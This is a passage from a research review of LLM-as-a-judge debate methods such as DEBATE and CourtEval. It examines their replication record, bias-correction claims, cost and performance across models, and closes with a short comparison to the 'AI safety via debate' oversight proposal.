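Kumar and colleagues build on DEBATE in CourtEval. As in DEBATE, a Grader scores the text and a Critic attacks the score, but CourtEval adds a Defender that attacks the criticism. A Controller relays the messages, and the Grader sets a new score after receiving both sides. The Defender's prompt mirrors the Critic's, with an instruction to criticise the feedback as much as possible. Kumar and colleagues describe the stopping rule inconsistently. In their text, the exchange ends when either the Critic or the Defender is satisfied, but in their pseudocode it ends only when both are.

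In one of their examples, people gave a summary about the footballer Jordan Henderson's new contract a 2 for coherence, and the Grader gave it a 3. The Critic then argued for 1 and the Defender for 2, and the Grader settled on 2. In another example about Henderson's contract, also with a human score of 2, the Critic argued for 2 and the Defender for the original 3, and the Grader sided with the Critic. Here, unlike in DEBATE's two printed examples, a critic lowers a score that was too high.

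With GPT-4o, CourtEval's average ρ on SummEval was 0.621, against 0.592 for DEBATE. On Topical-Chat, its average r was 0.748, against 0.696 for DEBATE. Even with its Defender, CourtEval still gave some summaries a 2 or 3 for fluency because of small capitalisation or punctuation errors, where people gave a 4 or 5.

The extra role adds to both running time and price. Four rounds take twelve times as long, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that rating one text on one aspect costs $0.0377, for about 19,300 input tokens and 2,700 output tokens. At that rate, rating all of SummEval on four aspects would cost about $240. The estimate assumes $1.25 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. They quote GPT-4o prices twice as high elsewhere in the paper, which would double the cost.

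### The record of replication

Kumar and colleagues state that they reproduced the DEBATE, G-Eval and ChatEval results in their table themselves. If so, the table would be an independent check on the 2024 results. However, their SummEval figures contain several regularities like the even gap already noted for DEBATE with GPT-4o. Each row below covers eight correlations, ρ and τ for each of four aspects.

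| Evaluator | Model in 2024 | Model in 2025 | 2025 figures relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEBATE | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 0.004 or 0.005 lower |
| DEBATE | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 0.979 to 0.981 times |
| G-Eval | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 0.969 to 0.971 times |
| ChatEval | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 0.992 to 0.993 times |

By contrast, when Kim and colleagues re-ran G-Eval, one aspect fell by 0.060 and another rose by 0.093. Nine of the ten SummEval figures for G-Eval with GPT-3.5 in the 2025 table are identical to those for GPTScore, a different evaluator, in the 2024 table. The tables do not show what caused the changes or the matching figures, but the doubt about the GPT-4o results for DEBATE extends to all these rows.

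DEBATE's rows for Topical-Chat do not show the pattern. With GPT-4o, its eight correlations are between 0.009 and 0.101 lower than in 2024. The Gemini results on that dataset have another regularity, though, because each of CourtEval's eight correlations is exactly 0.010 higher than DEBATE's. That makes it harder to say how much the Defender adds.

The 2025 results with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, have no counterpart in the 2024 table, so they cannot be checked against it. With this model, DEBATE scored higher than G-Eval on both SummEval (ρ of 0.421 compared with 0.342) and Topical-Chat (r of 0.423 compared with 0.378). This is the closest thing to a fresh test of DEBATE, but Kumar and colleagues did not run the plain critic on any model, so the results do not show whether the devil's advocate caused the higher scores.

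Nobody else appears to have published a re-run of DEBATE on these datasets. Kim and colleagues link to AutoGen and to G-Eval's code but apparently released no code of their own, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to rebuild it from the printed prompts. Later surveys sometimes treat the original result as settled. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), for example, concludes from DEBATE's benchmark scores that the devil's advocate improves judgement, but it adds no new data and doesn't mention the plain critic.

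## Whether a critic removes an evaluator's bias

Kim and colleagues explain DEBATE's results as the correction of bias. Their explanation makes three claims:

- A single judge has biases that pull its scores away from human ones.
- An opponent exposes these biases, even when it is a copy of the same model.
- The revised score is therefore closer to the human one.

Later experiments test these claims more directly than the 2024 correlations do, mostly on other systems.

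### The biases of a single judge

There is good evidence that single judges are unreliable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 650 questions. Each question had six answers, and the models compared every pair in both orders. A stable judge prefers the same answer whichever comes first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most stable of the 13, failed to do so on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when one model had written all six. GPT-5-Chat failed on 14% and 44%. Human judges failed on about 15% and 33%, but different people judged the two orders, so these figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

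Feng and colleagues attribute much of the instability to criteria that shift from one pair to the next. When a judge wrote its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair, inconsistency fell by 16% without a debate opponent.

DEBATE scores one text at a time, so position bias cannot affect it. An evaluator can still be too harsh, but if it is equally harsh on every text, correcting this would not change ρ, the correlation with human ratings. If DEBATE's higher ρ comes from correcting bias, the bias must therefore vary from text to text. For example, an evaluator that gives too much weight to capital letters penalises only the summaries that lack them.

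### An opponent made from the same model

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a judge and a critic much like DEBATE's Scorer and Critic. The judge scores two answers to a question, and the higher-scoring answer wins. The critic criticises the judgment and adds its own assessment. Its instructions encourage it to reach a different verdict. The judge then keeps or revises its scores, and its verdict after three rounds is final. Unlike in DEBATE, the exchange never stops early.

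Ma and colleagues measured bias by changing the prompt in ways that should not affect the verdict and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini in both roles, on 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

| Change to the prompt | Judge alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
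| Lengthen the second answer | 0.716 | 0.637 | 0.617 | 0.598 |
| Add that most people prefer one answer | 0.746 | 0.667 | 0.692 | 0.704 |
| Ask the judge to reason through the task first | 0.835 | 0.731 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Consistency fell in the first round for all four changes and did not recover in later rounds. The same drop occurred in all nine pairings of judge and critic, and on a second dataset. When DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest models in the test, debated a copy of itself, its consistency on the order swap fell from 0.821 to 0.715.

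These figures measure consistency, not agreement with people. A judge that always picked the worse answer, in either order, would score a perfect 1. Consistency can also fall while position bias stays the same. Leaving ties aside, if the critic made the judge reverse one verdict in eight at random, consistency on the order swap would drop from 0.793 to about 0.665. A critic told to disagree could well have this effect, because it argues against correct verdicts as well as mistaken ones. Whether the critic increased the bias or only added random reversals, it did not make the verdict depend less on irrelevant things, as Kim and colleagues' explanation requires.

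A critic without the judge's bias did better. Ma and colleagues modified a Qwen model with PINE, a method that stops the order of the answers from influencing the model. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 0.793 alone to 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three. When the critic was Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model from another developer, GPT-4o-mini's consistency fell to 0.744 after one round. The PINE critic did not always help. On the second dataset, Llama 3.3 70B as the judge scored 0.823 alone and ended at 0.788 with the PINE critic.

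Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval, the 2023 panel of personas, with their own order-swap test. With a small Qwen3 model, the share of inconsistent pairs was higher for ChatEval than for a single judge, rising from 13% to 33% on the easier answers and from 39% to 65% on the harder ones. A larger Qwen3 model also got worse on the easier answers but improved from 65% to 52% on the harder ones. That improvement is doubtful, because the paper's main results list 41% for the same model judging the harder answers alone. Changing the personas, the number of rounds or the speaking order did not bring ChatEval up to the level of a single judge.

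Panels of different models that judged separately and then pooled their verdicts usually did slightly better than their best member. On the harder answers, a panel of three strong models was inconsistent on 24.5% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. For a weaker panel, the rate was 40.0%, compared with 41.5% for its best member.

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, measured agreement with people directly. It combined 25 open models with 15 ways of prompting them, and compared their choices between two answers with human choices on four datasets. A plain request to pick the better answer matched the human choice 66.2% of the time. Debate between several roles matched it 62.4% of the time after one round and 62.3% after two. One of the datasets pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks appealing, which is where an opponent should be most useful. Debate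 made no significant difference there, matching the human choice 53.9% of the time after one round, compared with 53.5% for the plain request. However, the roles were meant to supply different perspectives, so the study tests discussion more than devil's advocacy.

### Where the revised scores end up

Even if a critic exposes some errors, the scorer may revise in the wrong direction. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* with six models on 700 SummEval summaries and 600 Korean essays. In their main design, the same model plays a strict judge and a lenient judge, who first score a text separately. The strict judge is told to assume a summary has flaws until the evidence proves otherwise, and the lenient judge is told to give the benefit of the doubt. Over four more rounds, each sees the other's scores and reasons and may revise its own scores. The final score is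 the average of the two judges' scores.

The table gives the SummEval results, averaged over the six models.

| Evaluator | Mean score | ρ | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 4.29 | | |
| Single judge | 3.94 | 0.458 | 0.682 |
| Strict judge alone | 3.67 | 0.447 | 0.884 |
| Lenient judge alone | 4.23 | 0.417 | 0.498 |
| Two neutral judges debating | 3.96 | 0.447 | 0.687 |
| Strict and lenient judges debating | 3.83 | 0.409 | 0.813 |

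The single judge already scored more harshly than people, and debate between a strict and a lenient judge made the scores harsher still. Averaging the strict and lenient judges' scores without debate would have given a mean of 3.95, so the lenient judge must have changed its scores more than the strict one did. Two neutral judges nearly matched the single judge, which suggests that the strict role caused most of the loss, not the discussion itself. On the Korean essays, however, two neutral judges also did worse than the single judge (ρ of 0.451 compared with 0.504), and the strict and lenient pair reached only 0.424.

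Another possible cause was that each judge anchored on the other's score. Song and colleagues therefore hid the scores and let the judges exchange only their reasons. Agreement with human ratings got worse, and ρ on SummEval fell to 0.368.

The lenient judge had the smallest error but a lower ρ than the single judge. Most SummEval scores are high, so a lenient evaluator gives scores close to them even if it ranks the summaries poorly.

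The models also differed widely around this average. Debate between the strict and lenient judges cut ρ on SummEval from 0.481 to 0.296 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.415 to 0.294 for Gemma 3 12B. For the other four models, ρ barely changed on average. It rose for Qwen3.5-27B, from 0.590 to 0.612, although that model's RMSE worsened from 0.799 to 0.969. Error rose more consistently, in five of the six models.

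Song and colleagues were not trying to replicate any one earlier system, and their design differs from DEBATE in ways that could matter. Their strict judge rates the text and always leans towards a low score, whereas DEBATE's Critic can argue for a higher one. They average two scores, while DEBATE keeps only the Scorer's. They also used small models, GPT-4o-mini and five open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that two models can settle on a score further from the human one than the score a single judge would have started with, but it does not overturn DEBATE's results.

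### Opposite stances and missed errors

The best evidence for assigned opposition comes from a task with clearer right answers. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) used debate to check whether everything in a summary follows from its source. Two copies of a model are told that they have already called the summary faithful, and two that they have called it unfaithful, whatever the model would have said by itself. The four debate for up to three rounds, and if they still disagree, further copies read the arguments and vote.

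The results below are for summaries of meetings, with Llama 3 70B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries. The last column, d′, is an index from signal detection theory that separates the ability to tell faulty summaries from sound ones from a general readiness to raise the alarm. It can be calculated from the published error rates:

d′ = z(share of faulty summaries flagged) − z(share of sound summaries flagged)

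Here z is the point on a standard normal curve that has the given share of the area below it.

| Evaluator | Errors missed | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 57.1% | 6.6% | 68.2% | 1.3 |
| Debate without assigned stances | 58.2% | 3.6% | 69.1% | 1.6 |
| Debate with assigned stances | 26.5% | 25.0% | 75.1% | 1.3 |
| Three debates with assigned stances, pooled | 29.6% | 12.4% | 78.1% | 1.7 |

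Debate without stances was 69.1% accurate, the same as a majority vote over repeated answers from one model. Assigning stances added six points, which is similar to the gap between DEBATE and the plain critic.

However, d′ suggests that the stances mostly made the evaluator more likely to report errors. It missed far fewer errors but raised nearly four times as many false alarms, and its ability to tell good summaries from bad ones was about the same as the single model's. The improvement in that ability seems to have come from pooling three separate debates. The d′ values are rough because d′ assumes normal distributions and the published error rates do not quite match the accuracies in the last two rows.

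On another dataset, MediaSum, the verdict also depended heavily on how many agents started on each side. When three of five agents started with the stance "unfaithful", the pooled debates missed 37% of errors and wrongly flagged 23% of sound summaries. When two did, the debates missed 72% of errors and wrongly flagged 4% of sound summaries.

The judge's initial bias may explain why the results of Koupaee and colleagues differ from those of Song and colleagues. The single model in the faithfulness test was too trusting and missed more than half of the errors, so pressure to find fault helped. Song and colleagues' single judge was already too harsh, and the same kind of pressure made it worse. An opponent can therefore improve a score without identifying the judge's bias, as long as it pushes in the opposite direction. If so, whoever writes the prompt would need to know in advance whether the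 judge is too lenient or too harsh.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* reports larger gains. Advocates argue for each of two answers, a judge scores their arguments, and a jury of model copies with different personas decides. On MT-Bench, the best version agreed with people 86.3% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a single GPT-4 Turbo judge. A one-round version that uses less compute reached 85.1%. Most of its gain came from increasing the jury from one juror to five, which added 8.8 points, while personas added another 3.8. The version with one juror and no persona scored 72.5%, the same as the single judge. Either that figure is the single judge's result, or the advocates' arguments made no difference when only one juror read them.

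Results for essay scoring are mixed. In *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an advocate describes an essay's strengths, a skeptic describes its weaknesses, and a judge scores it with the help of similar essays that people have already scored. One test used essays to which at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest possible score. In the larger of two sets, with 2,474 cases, a judge with neither debate nor scored examples came within one point of that extreme score 42% of the time. Debate alone raised this to 58%, scored examples alone to 75%, and the two together to 80%. In the smaller set, with only 67 cases, debate alone lowered the figure from 76% to 64%.

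Keramati and colleagues also examined 173 cases in which two human raters roughly agreed and the full system's score was more than a point from their average. In 146 of them, the system's score was too low. The most common fault was that the judge had adopted the debate's framing of the essay, which happened in about a third of the cases. In another 17%, the judge had accepted a spurious claim made in the debate.

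### Whether the gain lasts as models improve

DEBATE's lead over G-Eval in average ρ on SummEval was smaller with better models, at about 0.13 with Gemini Pro, 0.085 with GPT-3.5 and 0.064 with GPT-4. But a better model also leaves less room for improvement. With both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, DEBATE closed about 14% of the gap between G-Eval's ρ and a perfect 1. On Topical-Chat, the lead in average r did not shrink with better models. It was 0.12 with Gemini Pro, 0.10 with GPT-3.5 and 0.12 with GPT-4.

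The lead over the plain critic was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5 on both datasets: 0.090 versus 0.122 on SummEval, and 0.079 versus 0.131 on Topical-Chat. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

With 25 models, Liu, Shi and colleagues could look for a trend more systematically. For each model, they calculated how much the most successful of the 14 more elaborate prompting methods improved accuracy over the plain request. The gain was 9.4 points for Mistral 7B but only 3.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, and across all 25 models it correlated negatively (−0.455) with accuracy on the plain request. Part of this correlation may be a statistical artefact, since a low score by chance on the plain request also makes the calculated gain larger.

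In tests by Liu, Shi and colleagues, debate scored about four points lower than a plain request on average, but just 0.7 points lower (84.1% compared with 84.8%) when they counted only the best model for each dataset. Debate therefore did less harm with strong models, the opposite of what one would expect if it mainly helped weak ones. Koupaee and colleagues likewise found that, on MediaSum, debate with assigned stances raised the balanced accuracy of Llama 3 8B by 3.4 points and that of the stronger Llama 3 70B by at least 10. Weak models may be unable to produce or recognise good criticism.

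Tests on newer models are inconclusive. The two Qwen3.5 models in Song and colleagues' study date from 2026, and both ranked summaries slightly better after a strict-versus-lenient debate, but with larger errors. Keramati and colleagues used GPT-5, but their main results compare its debate scores with older methods and weaker models rather than with GPT-5 judging alone. No published study appears to compare DEBATE with a single judge on the strongest models of late 2026.

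In *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), You, Cai and colleagues compared five evaluators on three benchmarks and found "uneven agentic gains". All five carry out explicit checks before deciding, and some use several agents. They think such evaluators are most needed where a verdict depends on evidence outside the prompt, such as the result of running a program or the contents of a cited source. DEBATE's Critic has no such evidence. It receives the same article and summary as the Scorer, so it can only add another reading of them.

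### Debate as a form of oversight

The word "debate" also refers to a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge who could not settle the question alone. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so the judge would reach the true answer. Khan and colleagues tested a version of this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and model judges answered 76%, compared with 48%. DEBATE does not test this idea. Its Scorer and Critic are copies of one model that see the same text, so neither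 knows more than the other, and the Critic attacks a score without having to defend a different one. DEBATE succeeds if it matches the average opinion of a few human raters, and for an aspect such as coherence or engagingness there may be no further truth for a debate to uncover.
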